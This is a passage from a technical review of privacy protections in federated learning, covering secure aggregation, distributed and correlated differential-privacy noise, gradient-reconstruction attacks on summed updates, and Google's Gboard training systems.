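With B = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ten hospitals with 10,000 records each could at best reach ε ≈ 0.25 per round for a model with 1,000 parameters, and only if its gradients varied equally in every direction. For a model with a million parameters, they would have less than a tenth of the records needed for any guarantee.

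Real updates almost never meet these conditions. Deep neural networks usually have more parameters than training records, so the sum has no randomness in some directions. A guarantee is still possible if all gradients stay within the same smaller space, but checking this would require seeing the individual gradients that secure aggregation is meant to hide. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clients still need to add noise.

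### Recovering sentences from a sum

If every client takes a single training step, the average of their updates, weighted by how much data each holds, equals the update from one batch containing all their records. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) notes that the server can calculate this pooled gradient from the change in the model, without seeing any individual update. An attacker trying to reconstruct the records therefore faces much the same problem with five clients holding 20 records each as with one client holding 100.

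In November 2026, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues reported in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* that they had recovered private sentences word for word from averages of several clients' updates. The attacker is an ordinary client who follows the protocol, calculates the average from two successive models and subtracts its own contribution. Secure aggregation wouldn't prevent this, because the client uses only the models it is supposed to receive.

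Each time the attack recovers a sentence, it removes that sentence's contribution from the sum, which makes others easier to find. In one test, four clients contributed 128 excerpts from film reviews. The first pass recovered 51 of them exactly, and further passes raised the total to 100.

The amount of text in the sum affected how much could be recovered more than the number of clients did. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered a little over 40% of 512 short sentences whether 64 clients contributed eight each or four clients contributed 128 each. A small group can therefore gain some protection by using larger batches.

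Recovery also depends on the model's hidden dimension, the number of values it uses to represent each token (a word or part of a word). The attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences even when the sum covered up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension, but recovery approached zero with much more text. The largest sum Shrikanth and colleagues tested covered 65,536 tokens. In McMahan and colleagues' language-model experiment, 5,000 users with up to 1,600 words each could contribute eight million words per round, more than 100 times as much.

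The attack is also less reliable outside one family of language models. Shrikanth and colleagues report that every sentence it recovered was correct, but this doesn't hold for longer texts. In a test on emails, 20% of the recovered sentences were wrong when the texts had up to 64 tokens, and a third were wrong at 96.

Clipping alone did not affect the attack. Gaussian noise reduced exact recovery to zero at every level tested, although an attack designed for noisy sums might do better.

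### Servers that break the protocol

A dishonest server can get around secure aggregation. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) developed two attacks that reveal information about individual clients' data regardless of how many clients take part. The attacks work even if the cryptography is perfect, because they exploit how federated learning uses it. Zhang and colleagues explain that such attacks make clients' updates fall into different parts of the parameter space, so summing them no longer hides each one.

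Larger groups therefore don't help against this kind of server. Clients need a way to check what the server sends them or a reason to trust that it follows the protocol.

### What a few institutions gain from cryptography

Having few users weakens secure aggregation and makes privacy noise more harmful to the model. Whether cryptography is worthwhile for a small group depends on whom its members want protection from.

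Suppose five hospitals trust one another but not the company that runs their server. Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from the company with little overhead. But the company still sees the sum of only five updates and may be able to reconstruct records from it.

The hospitals can avoid this by hiding the sum from the server as well. In the drug-discovery project, only the pharmaceutical companies learned the combined model. The two-server protocol of Beguier and colleagues can do the same, as can encryption schemes in which clients hold the key. The group's size then doesn't affect protection against servers that don't collude with each other or with a client.

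If the hospitals don't trust one another, cryptography helps much less. Each hospital can calculate the sum of the other four updates from the models it receives, and four colluding hospitals can calculate the fifth's update exactly. To limit what they learn about one another's patients, the hospitals need noise or contracts that forbid such attacks.

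## How much noise is saved by combining secure aggregation with differential privacy?

Secure aggregation lets clients who don't trust the server divide the privacy noise among themselves, so that each adds only a small share. In a cohort of m clients, the noise in the average is up to √m times smaller than if each client added the full noise itself, or about 3 times smaller with 10 clients and 32 times with 1,000. This matches the noise a trusted server would add but doesn't go below it, so the noise is still far too high for ten clients training a large model. Clients who collude or drop out reduce the saving, and small groups lose the most.

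### Splitting the noise

With distributed differential privacy, each client clips its update to length S and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation zS/√m to every parameter. Secure aggregation then gives the server only the sum. The variances of independent noise add up, so the variance of the noise in the sum is

m · (zS/√m)² = z²S²,

as if a trusted server had added it. With full local noise, each client adds zS, and the variance in the sum is m times as large. The table compares the two for a million parameters with S = 1 and z = 1.

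| Cohort m | Noise each client adds per parameter, distributed | Noise each client adds per parameter, local | Length of the noise in the average, distributed | Length of the noise in the average, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 1 | 100 | 316 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 1 | 1 | 32 |

Each update has a length of at most 1. Dividing the noise among 1,000 clients can make an unusable average usable, but with 10 clients, the noise is at least 100 times as long as the average update whether or not they divide it.

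A client's share of the noise gives its update little protection by itself, as Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021) explain in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*. In the example, the sum has ε ≈ 5.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵ after one round. If the cryptography failed and the server read a single update, ε would be about 20 with 10 clients and 650 with 1,000. If each client added the full noise locally, ε would stay at 5.3. Larger cohorts therefore save more noise but depend more on secure aggregation.

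### Clients who collude or drop out

Every client knows its own noise and can subtract it from the sum. If some clients collude with the server, the noise from the others has to be enough on its own. Truex, Steinke and colleagues (2018), in *A Hybrid Approach to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, therefore set the noise according to h, the minimum number of clients who don't collude. Each client adds noise of variance z²S²/(h − 1). They subtract 1 because even a client who doesn't collude may be curious and remove its own noise. When all m clients take part, the noise in the sum has standard deviation

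zS · √(m/(h − 1)).

The table shows how many times larger this is than central noise.

| Cohort m | Nobody colludes | Two clients collude | Half of the clients collude | Full local noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.58 | 3.16 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.49 | 4.47 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 31.6 |

Two colluding clients have almost no effect on the noise saving in a group of 1,000, but they eliminate it in a group of four. If half the clients collude, the extra noise is similar in all but the smallest groups, and a large group still saves much more than a small one.

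Truex and colleagues use an encryption scheme in which m − h + 1 clients have to cooperate to decrypt anything. If a project assumes that nobody colludes, h equals m, so one client is enough to decrypt and each client adds only a small share of the noise. A single client who colludes with the server could then decrypt everyone's updates, each protected only by that small share.

Dropouts have a similar effect, because clients that drop out don't contribute their noise. If one of five clients drops out, the noise variance falls by a fifth and the privacy loss ρ for that round rises by 25%. If 100 of 1,000 drop out, ρ rises by 11%. Kairouz and colleagues calculated the privacy loss for different dropout rates and found that the guarantee weakens gradually as more clients drop out. The server can add the missing noise to protect clients from people who see only the model, but this doesn't protect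 them from the server, which can subtract the noise it added.

Clients can allow for dropouts by each adding more noise. Small groups need a larger margin because their dropout rate varies more from round to round. If each client has a 10% chance of dropping out, a group of 10 loses more than two clients in about 7% of rounds, and a group of 1,000 loses more than 114 about as often. To have enough noise in the other 93% of rounds, the small group has to allow for losing a fifth of its noise and the large group about a ninth.

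Truex and colleagues measured the saving with decision trees, which a server can build from counts of records. They divided 12,960 nursery school applications among different numbers of clients, protected individual records at ε = 0.5 and assumed that nobody colluded. When the clients shared the noise, accuracy stayed about the same as their number grew. When each client added the full amount of noise, accuracy approached that of random guessing at 25 clients and fell below it by 100. Dividing the records among more clients doesn't change the total counts, so the loss of accuracy must come from the noise. Few other experiments separate the effect of more users from the effect of different data so clearly.

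### Noise in whole numbers

Secure aggregation adds whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, but Gaussian noise isn't limited to whole numbers. Clients can't simply add Gaussian noise and round the result, because the rounded total then depends on more than the noisy sum, and the usual proof of privacy no longer applies. For example, 0.4 + 0.4 and 0.8 + 0 have the same sum, but rounding each number first gives totals of 0 and 1.

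Kairouz and colleagues use noise that consists of whole numbers from the start. Each client prepares its update in five steps:

1. It clips the update to length S and divides it by a grid spacing γ.
2. It flips the signs of randomly chosen entries and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix, which spreads the update's length evenly over its entries. All clients use the same signs and matrix, so the server can reverse this step for the sum.
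3. It randomly rounds each entry up or down. If the rounded update is too long, the client rounds again.
4. It adds discrete Gaussian noise, which takes the whole number x with probability proportional to exp(−x²/(2s²)), where s ≈ zS/(γ√m).
5. It wraps each entry into a range of 2ᵇ whole numbers, which takes b bits, and sends the result through secure aggregation.

A sum of discrete Gaussian variables is not exactly discrete Gaussian, which some earlier work overlooked. Kairouz and colleagues prove that the difference is tiny. For two variables of variance 3, the probability of any total differs from that under a true discrete Gaussian by a factor of less than 1 + 10⁻¹². The privacy loss per round is therefore close to the central-model value of 1/(2z²). Another earlier method gave all clients the same secret seed for the noise, which allowed any curious client to remove all the noise.

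The number of bits matters because the range has to hold the noisy sum. With fewer bits, the grid spacing has to be wider, and rounding to a wide grid can make updates longer than S. This can increase their squared length by about γ²d/4, so the clients have to add more noise, which requires a still wider range.

Suppose 100 clients train a million parameters with S = 1 and z = 1, and the range covers four standard deviations on each side. According to Kairouz and colleagues' formulas, rounding then increases the necessary noise by about 0.2% with 16 bits, 3% with 14 and 15% with 13. With 12 bits, no amount of noise is enough, because each increase in noise widens the grid and lengthens the updates by at least as much.

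Kairouz and colleagues tested the method on handwritten characters from 3,400 writers and on two text tasks using posts by 342,477 Stack Overflow users. With 60 to 100 clients per cohort and up to 16 bits per parameter, the method was essentially as accurate as central Gaussian noise. On one text task, training with 12 bits converged only at ε = 15. The method also matched central noise in a test with 1,000 clients per round and 18 bits.

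These ε values assume the sampling is secret, so they don't hold against a server that chooses the cohort. In the test with 1,000 clients, z ≈ 0.5 gave ε ≈ 10 against someone who sees only the model. A client who joins five rounds at that noise level has ρ = 10 against the server, which gives ε ≈ 34 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

### How much data each client has to send

Chen, Choquette-Choo and Kairouz (2021), in *Communication Efficient Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation and Differential Privacy*, prove a lower limit on communication. To match the error of central noise on the hardest data, each client has to send at least on the order of

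d · log(m²ε²/d)

bits. For a million parameters, ε = 1 and 10,000 clients, this is about 7 bits per parameter without constants. With 1,000 clients or fewer, the logarithm is zero or negative, so the limit rules nothing out.

A later result also covers smaller cohorts. Chen, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2022), in *The Fundamental Price of Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, show that with m clients and d parameters, min(m²ε², d) bits per client are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 clients, ε = 1 and a million parameters, that is 10,000 bits per client, or 0.01 bits per parameter.

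Small cohorts can compress their updates more because the noise hides more of the information. If m²ε² is below d, the smallest achievable squared error, d/(m²ε²), is above 1, the largest squared length the average can have. On the hardest data, sending the average precisely therefore gains little.

The compression has to be linear, because the server can recover only the sum. In sketching, each client adds every parameter, with a random sign, to a few randomly chosen cells of a much smaller table. All clients use the same cells and signs, so the sum of their tables equals the table of the summed update, and the server can estimate that update's parameters from it.

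In their 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues compressed updates by a factor of up to 50 at z = 0.5 without a significant loss of accuracy. The method in the 2022 paper needed less than 1.2 bits per parameter at realistic privacy levels. In conference slides on that paper, Choquette-Choo, Chen and colleagues reduced this to 0.24 bits by combining 50-fold sketching with 12-bit numbers. That test had 100 clients per round and allowed accuracy to fall by up to 1% of its original value. In another test, which allowed a fall of up to 4%, they could compress updates by a factor of about 3 without noise and 10 at z = 0.5.

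Compression can also conflict with privacy. *PREAMBLE* (2025) points out that random projections can increase how much one client could influence the result, which would require more noise. It proposes that clients send only a few blocks of parameters and use secret sharing to hide which blocks they chose.

### Several local steps under record-level privacy

Under user-level privacy, clients can take any number of local steps before they add noise, because clipping the final update limits each client's whole contribution. Record-level privacy is harder to combine with local training because each client clips the gradient of every record, but the same record can affect every local step. Clients have usually had to communicate after each step to get the full saving from secure aggregation.

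Heikkilä (2024) proposes an analysis in *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* that would remove this restriction. Each client adds its share of the noise at every local step, but the server receives only the total over all k steps. If it received the noisy sum after each step instead, the total privacy loss would be k/(2z²), ignoring any benefit from sampling records. The total can be computed from those sums, and further computation on a protected output can't weaken the guarantee. Heikkilä therefore concludes that k local steps in one round cause no more privacy loss than k rounds with one step each.

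In Heikkilä's tests, clients took either one local step per round or a full pass through their data, which took 11 to 20 steps. With the same number of rounds and the same stated privacy, the full pass raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points on images of clothing and 4 points on photographs, both with 10 clients. Accuracy also rose by about 4 points on income data with 51 clients, one for each US state and one for Puerto Rico.

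However, the proof does not account for a difference between k local steps and k rounds. After a round, all clients continue from the same public model, but between local steps each client continues from its own private model, which one record may have changed. That change can then alter the gradients of all the client's other records in the next step.

For example, suppose 10,000 clients each add noise of standard deviation 0.1 at each of two steps, so the noise in the sum has standard deviation 10 at each step. One client has 100 records and a one-parameter model that starts at 0, with a step size of 1. Each record's gradient is 0 at the start and −1 once the parameter falls below −0.5, as can happen with the hinge loss used in many classifiers.

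If this client also holds a record whose gradient is always 1, the first step moves its parameter to about −1. At the second step, the other 100 records contribute −100. The extra record therefore changes the client's total over both steps by 98, while the analysis allows for a change of only 2. The combined noise is about 14, so the server can easily tell whether the client has the record.

Each client's own noise still provides a local guarantee, because that guarantee covers every local step. With Gaussian noise and m clients, the local guarantee's privacy loss ρ is about m times the claimed value. For 10 clients, a claimed ρ of 0.5 would become about 5. Local steps do improve accuracy, but the proven privacy guarantee is weaker than the stated one.

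The neural-network results of Truex and colleagues have the same problem. They trained on handwritten digits with 10 clients. Each client went through its data once per round and added noise to every batch. Heikkilä also notes that the paper doesn't provide the proof this procedure needs. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Noise multiplier | Stated ε | Full local noise | Shared noise | Central noise |
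|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.723 | 0.90 | About 0.95 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.864 | 0.957 | 0.960 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.973 |

Sharing the noise among clients helps most when the noise is large. Truex and colleagues also tested how trust affects a simpler classifier. Its score was 0.87 when they assumed that none of the 10 clients colluded, 0.85 when they trusted only half, and 0.75 with full local noise. These clients also took many local steps per round, so both experiments show how accuracy responds to less noise but don't compare the methods at equal proven privacy.

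### Noise that partly cancels between rounds

A trusted server can reduce the noise further by making later noise cancel some of the earlier noise, because the model depends on the running total of all updates. In one version, the server keeps noisy sums over blocks of 1, 2, 4 and more rounds, and builds each running total from a few blocks. Over 512 rounds, each update enters 10 blocks, so every block needs √10 times as much noise, but a running total combines at most 9 blocks. If each client joins only once, the noise in the total is at most √90 · zS ≈ 9.5zS. With fresh noise in every round, it would reach √512 · zS ≈ 23zS by the last round.

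An untrusted server can't cancel the noise because it would need access to the noise to do so, and the clients who added it may be absent from the next round. Bienstock, Kumar and Polychroniadou (2025), in *DMM*, solve this by having each cohort pass its noise and updates to the next cohort as encrypted secret shares. The new clients combine these shares with their own updates and fresh noise, and the server sees only the noisy results.

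Bienstock and colleagues compared their method with that of Kairouz and colleagues on handwritten characters, with 40 clients per round. The newer method was clearly more accurate at several values of ε, even though only the older one used secret sampling to lower its ε. Bienstock and colleagues tested both an optimised noise pattern and the simpler block pattern, which was slightly less accurate but used far fewer resources. The resource figures below don't include secure aggregation itself.

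| Cohort | Pattern of noise | Computing time per client | Traffic per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Optimised | 160 s | 2.1 GB |
| 40 | Blocks | 1.8 s | 24 MB |
| 20,000 | Optimised | 0.85 s | 4.3 MB |
| 20,000 | Blocks | 0.01 s | 60 kB |

Larger cohorts reduce each client's overhead because each share can hold more numbers. The tests assume that fewer than a third of the clients in each cohort collude or drop out.

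A few hospitals that all join every round would gain little from correlated noise under user-level privacy. If one hospital's updates all point in the same direction, they change the final total by T · S over T rounds, and hiding this change takes noise of T · zS. Independent noise in each round, set for the same total privacy loss, adds up to exactly this amount. Correlated noise could make intermediate models more accurate, but not the final total.

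### A direct comparison that saves no noise

*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) compares no protection, local noise alone, cryptography alone, and noise combined with cryptography (DDP-SA). In the cryptographic step, each client splits its update into random parts for three servers. The model has three parameters and learns the formula y = x₁ + x₂ + 1 from artificial data. R² is the share of the variation in y that the model explains.

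| Protection | Optimiser and step size | Rounds | Total time | Time per round | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | SGD, 0.1 | 1,041 | 112 min | 6.5 s | 0.9999 |
| Local noise | Adam, 0.001 | 1,222 | 172 min | 8.4 s | 0.9357 |
| Cryptography | SGD, 0.1 | 1,035 | 138 min | 8.0 s | 0.9999 |
| Both | Adam, 0.001 | 1,218 | 203 min | 10.0 s | 0.9666 |

The paper also gives doubled figures, from 2,070 to 2,444 rounds, apparently because it counts sending and receiving separately. Training with noise took about 17% more rounds, but it also used a different optimiser and a step size 100 times smaller. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the noise itself slowed training.

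DDP-SA uses the term "distributed differential privacy", but every client adds the full amount of local noise, and the paper's theorem gives the combination the same ε as local noise alone. Cryptography prevents the server from reading single noisy updates, but it doesn't reduce the noise in their sum. If six clients had each added only a share of Gaussian noise, the noise in the average could have been about 2.4 times smaller.

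The higher accuracy of DDP-SA compared with local noise is therefore hard to explain. Both methods should give the server the same noisy sum, apart from rounding to ten decimal places. Yet Wei and colleagues report better accuracy for DDP-SA at every privacy level and with every number of clients they tested. Random variation is unlikely to cause such a consistent difference, which suggests that the two implementations differed in some other way.

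It is also puzzling that accuracy with noise improved as the number of clients rose from two to six. Wei and colleagues attribute the improvement to averaging. But if they divided the same 6,000 training records among more clients, their algorithm would make the noise in the average √3 ≈ 1.7 times larger with six clients than with two, and accuracy should have fallen. The larger groups may have had more data in total.

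The timings are more informative, at least for this software. Cryptography added about 1.5 seconds per round, with or without noise. When both protections were active, clipping took 92% of each client's computing time and secret sharing took less than 1%. The model had only three parameters, so these proportions may not hold for a large one. An experiment to measure the saving in noise would need to use the same optimiser and total ε in every comparison, and have each client add only its share of the noise when using secure aggregation.

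## What do systems that train on thousands of phones per round use?

Google's keyboard, Gboard, is a well-documented case of private training on phones. Since 2022, Google has protected Gboard's language models with noise added by the server that partly cancels from round to round, usually training on 6,500 phones per round. In 2023, it combined secure aggregation with noise added by the phones for another Android feature, but the formal privacy guarantee was very weak. A system that Google described in September 2026 requires trust in isolated hardware instead of the server. It also lets Google control how often each phone's data enters training, which nearly halved the noise needed for one model.

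### Noise that cancels between rounds

A server can't sample phones freely, because a phone trains only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection. In 2020, Google trained a keyboard model with clipping and noise but gave no formal privacy guarantee. A strong guarantee would have required sampling phones uniformly, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*.

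Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues proposed DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader) in 2021. The server makes later noise cancel part of the earlier noise in the running total of updates, instead of relying on sampling.

*Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple version of correlated noise. In each round, the server draws new noise and subtracts a fixed share of the previous round's draw. Suppose the share is 90% and the first three draws for one parameter are 2, −1 and 3. The server adds 2 in round one, −1 − 1.8 = −2.8 in round two and 3 + 0.9 = 3.9 in round three. The noise in the running total is then 2 − 2.8 + 3.9 = 3.1, the latest draw plus 10% of the earlier ones, compared with 2 − 1 + 3 = 4 for independent noise.

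This cancellation requires larger noise draws. Someone who sees every round can recombine the noisy sums so that the noise is independent again. In the recombined values, a client's update appears at full size in its own round, at 90% in the next, 81% in the one after, and so on. The squares of these shares add up to about 5.3, so the noise has to be √5.3 ≈ 2.3 times as large as for an update that appears only once.

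Cancelling noise is still worthwhile, even though each draw must be larger. Suppose training lasts 100 rounds, each client joins once, and independent noise would need a standard deviation of 1 per round. The noise in the final total would then have a standard deviation of 10. With 90% cancellation, each draw has a standard deviation of 2.3, but the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only 3.2.

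Pillutla and colleagues simulated a run of 40 steps at equal privacy. An optimised pattern reduced the average error in the running total from 6.02 to 2.34, but raised the error in the individual steps from 1.10 to 1.70. The advantage grows with longer training. Under independent noise, the largest squared error in the total is proportional to the number of rounds, T. The simple version reduces this to √T if the cancelled share suits T, and the best patterns reduce it to a power of log T.

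Matrix factorisation is the general method for designing such patterns. Let G be a table with one row for each round's sum of updates, and let A be the matrix that turns these rows into running totals. Engineers split A into a product BC, and the server computes

B(CG + Z) = AG + BZ,

where Z is independent noise. C determines how much noise privacy requires, and B determines how much of it remains in the totals. A computer can search for the pair that gives the least total noise.

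The first version of DP-FTRL used the pattern of blocks of 1, 2, 4 and more rounds. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that replacing it with an optimised "banded" pattern lowered the privacy loss of one Gboard model from a zCDP of 0.52 to 0.24, with everything else unchanged. But the banded pattern requires the server to store hundreds of noise vectors, each as long as the model. It also works poorly if engineers misjudge in advance how long training will last or how soon phones will return.

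McMahan and colleagues propose a more flexible pattern, the buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT) mechanism. The server keeps about four running summaries of past noise, each fading at its own rate, and subtracts a weighted mix of them in every round. The example with 90% cancellation is the simplest case, with a single summary. In a test on Stack Overflow posts at ε = 2, BLT with three summaries predicted the next word correctly 23.13% of the time, compared with 23.21% for the banded pattern and 22.54% for blocks.

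### How often a phone joins and how soon it returns

Privacy loss under independent noise depends only on how many times a client participates. Correlated noise makes the gap between two participations matter too, because the traces that a client's updates leave in later rounds can overlap, and the overlapping parts add up if both updates point in the same direction.

The table continues the example with 90% cancellation. It gives the standard deviation each draw needs for the same privacy, with S = 1.

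| Participation of one client | Independent noise | Noise with 90% cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Twice, 50 rounds apart | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Twice, 10 rounds apart | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Twice, in successive rounds | 1.4 | 4.5 |

The required noise grows with the square root of the number of rounds a client joins if those rounds are far apart, and almost in proportion to that number if they are close together. The server therefore needs the maximum number of rounds any client will join and the minimum gap between them, and must set the noise for the client with the worst combination.

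A larger population lets each phone wait longer between rounds and join fewer times. If N phones take turns in cohorts of m, each can wait at most N/m rounds before it has to join again. With a million phones and a cohort of 6,500, that is 153 rounds, so some phones would have to join 20 times over 3,000 rounds. With 20 million phones and the same cohort size, none would need to join more than once.

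### Gboard with a trusted server

In February 2022, Google released a Spanish next-word model trained with DP-FTRL, with a zCDP of 0.81. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes it as the first Gboard model in production with a formal privacy guarantee. A year later, Google required differential privacy for all new federated training of Gboard language models.

Xu and colleagues report on more than twenty of these models, all small networks with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters. All the models in the table used cohorts of at least 6,500 phones and a noise multiplier of 7, and the server added the noise. A timer on each phone prevented the phone from joining again too soon.

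| Model | Estimated population | Timer | Rounds | Maximum participations | Minimum gap in rounds | zCDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 48 hours | 530 | 8 | 54 | 1.86 |
| German | 3.24 million | 48 hours | 930 | 4 | 212 | 0.48 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 million | 144 hours | 1,900 | 3 | 526 | 0.35 |
| English, US | 13 million | 48 hours | 2,800 | 7 | 371 | 1.31 |
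| English, US, with secure aggregation | 15 million | 144 hours | 1,360 | 2 | 622 | 0.25 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 144 hours | 3,600 | 3 | 909 | 0.45 |

The smallest population had the weakest guarantee even though its model trained for the fewest rounds. However, a large population helps only if the system spaces out each phone's participation. Thirteen million US phones could have allowed a gap of 2,000 rounds, but with a 48-hour timer the minimum was 371. When Google lengthened the Spanish model's timer from 24 to 144 hours, the minimum gap rose from 313 to 526 rounds, and zCDP fell from 0.81 to 0.35 with almost as many training rounds as before.

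A longer timer is hard to tune. The number of available phones rises and falls over the day, and training speed changes with it, so engineers learn the actual gap only afterwards. If the timer is too long, training may stall for lack of eligible phones.

Xu and colleagues also tested on live phones whether a small cohort can predict how well a large one will do. They compared cohorts of 500 at z = 0.54 with cohorts of 6,500 at z = 7, which puts nearly the same noise on the average. On more than three language tasks, the final models were about equally useful, though the larger cohort sometimes did slightly better. This supports the shortcut from McMahan and colleagues' 2017 experiments, which uses small cohorts to predict the accuracy of large ones. The privacy guarantee was much stronger with 6,500 phones, because z was 13 times as large.

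Pretraining on public web pages saved about 1,000 rounds at the same noise level. In live tests in five European languages, the private networks correctly predicted the next word 8 to 12% more often than the simpler models they replaced. Where Gboard already had neural networks trained without privacy, the private ones performed about as well.

Google added secure aggregation for two of the models, in US English and Spanish. The server still added the noise, so it saw the exact sum of each round. Training became noticeably slower, and secure aggregation did not work well with cohorts as large as the privacy guarantee required. By late 2024, Daly and colleagues counted more than thirty Gboard models with formal guarantees, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. These guarantees hold only if Google's server really adds the noise.

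### Secure aggregation with noise from the phones

To protect users from the server as well, Google let phones add the noise in Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that predicts which text a user wants to select. *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) describes the system, which uses distributed differential privacy with whole-number noise. Performance statistics from the phones go through the same protocol, so the server sees no individual measurements either. With 12 bits per parameter, the model was as accurate as with noise added by the server.

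With ε in the hundreds, the formal guarantee ruled out almost nothing. Hartmann and Kairouz therefore also measured memorisation directly by testing how strongly the model favoured examples planted in its training data over similar ones left out of training. By this measure, even small amounts of noise reduced memorisation by more than half.

Daly and colleagues say the gap between this result and the Gboard models exists because it is hard to use secret sampling or correlated noise when phones add the noise themselves. The remaining option was to add much more noise, which made the model worse.

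The guarantee also assumes that the server follows the protocol. A dishonest server could put one real phone in a cohort of fake clients that send zeros and add no noise. It would then see that phone's update with only the phone's own small share of noise.

### Training inside trusted hardware

Trusted execution environments are an alternative to trusting the server or relying on cryptography among clients. The processor isolates a program from the machine's operator. In a process called attestation, it also issues a signed fingerprint of the running software, which a phone can check before sending anything.

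*Toward provably private learning from federated data* describes how Google uses this for Gboard. Training has four steps:

1. Engineers publish an access policy in a public log. It contains the training program and fingerprints of the software that may run it.
2. Each phone checks the log, encrypts its training data and uploads it once. The encryption ties the data to that policy.
3. A key service, which itself runs in trusted hardware, gives the decryption keys only to machines that match the policy.
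4. These machines compute the updates, clip them, add central noise and release only the noisy models.

The phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates, so this system doesn't fit the original idea of federated learning, in which raw data stays on the device. Daly and colleagues had already proposed a broader definition in 2024, based on clients' control over which programs may use their data. Computing on servers removes the limits of a phone's processor, though Google has so far trained only models of up to 10 million parameters this way.

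Outsiders can read the published program and check that it adds the noise. The program can also set a maximum zCDP and stop training before exceeding it. Fake clients no longer weaken the guarantee, because the hardware adds the full amount of noise regardless of who takes part.

The system also has to prevent an operator from repeating a round, because averaging 100 repeats with fresh noise would shrink the noise tenfold. The key service therefore records how far training has progressed. If the program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206, it may restart from the states it saved after rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because it would then release the model of round 200 a second time.

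### What a planned schedule gains

In the new system, the server collects the uploads first and then plans the whole training run so that each phone's data is reused as late as possible. The old system's server had to use whichever phones were available.

Google trained a Japanese model in both systems for 3,000 rounds with cohorts of 6,500. In the old system, training took 38 days. Of 35.5 million available phones, 8.5 million contributed, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. Phones that were often available, or available at unpopular times, were more likely to take part, which can bias the model towards their users. In the new system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Most of the available phones that didn't upload had no suitable data.

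The paper reports the effect on noise for an English model, for which Google collected 11.8 million uploads. The table shows both systems after 5,000 rounds with cohorts of 6,500.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum participations | 8 | 3 |
| Minimum gap in rounds | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier for a zCDP of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The old run used a noise multiplier of 7.38, which corresponds to a zCDP of about 0.39 after 5,000 rounds. It would have needed a multiplier of 9.54 to match the new system's guarantee.

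Most of the improvement comes from fewer participations. If noise grows with the square root of the number of participations, going from 8 to 3 reduces it by a factor of 1.6. The full reduction is a factor of 1.85, and the rest comes from the longer gap between participations and a noise pattern optimised for that gap. Without the new schedule, at z = 9.54, matching the ratio of noise multiplier to cohort size would take a cohort of about 12,000 phones. This comparison understates the gain, because noise cancels better when participations are few and far apart.

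These multipliers aren't comparable with those for independent noise. With three participations and a zCDP of 0.232, independent noise would need a z of only 2.5. But later rounds wouldn't cancel any of it, so after 5,000 rounds the total would contain √5,000 ≈ 71 times the noise of a single round.

Google then tested English models in live use, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. The best model from the new system had a zCDP of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model already in production, after adjusting for the same type of noise. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

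Cutting the zCDP privacy budget to a third reduces ε by less than half, from about 7.5 to 4.1 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. This is a clear improvement, but 4.1 is still well above the ε of 1 at which an attacker gains little. This result was the best of several arms, and Google tried only one combination of cohort size and rounds per model, so the test doesn't show how far the budget could fall before typing suffers.

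### Why the required noise jumps

A plot in the paper shows how cohort size and the number of rounds affect the noise, for a population of 10 million and a zCDP of 0.5. The horizontal axis is the total work, T · m, the number of times phones' data enters training. The vertical axis is the cohort size divided by the noise multiplier, m/z. A higher value means less noise in the average.

The curves are sawtoothed, dropping suddenly each time the maximum number of participations rises by one. With cohorts of 6,500, it takes 1,538 rounds to use the data of 10 million phones once. In round 1,539, at least one phone must take part a second time. The guarantee covers every phone, so the possibility that one takes part twice raises the noise in all rounds, including the earlier ones.

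If the two participations are far apart, z must rise by a factor of about √2, which lowers m/z by roughly 30%. Going from two participations to three lowers m/z by about 18%, so the later drops are smaller.

This is why the paper recommends stopping just before a drop. The English model came fairly close, averaging 2.75 contributions per upload over 5,000 rounds (32.5 million contributions from 11.8 million uploads), when the maximum was three. The Japanese model's settings look less favourable because its 19.5 million contributions slightly exceeded its 17.8 million uploads, so some phones' data must have entered twice. Stopping after about 2,700 rounds instead of 3,000 would have avoided this and allowed z to fall by up to 30%.

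Suppose training is limited to 20 million contributions, two from each of 10 million phones. A cohort of 5,000 phones per round allows 4,000 rounds, and a cohort of 10,000 allows 2,000. Both require a similar noise multiplier z, so doubling the cohort nearly halves the noise in the average update but also halves the number of training rounds.

### What the operator still sees

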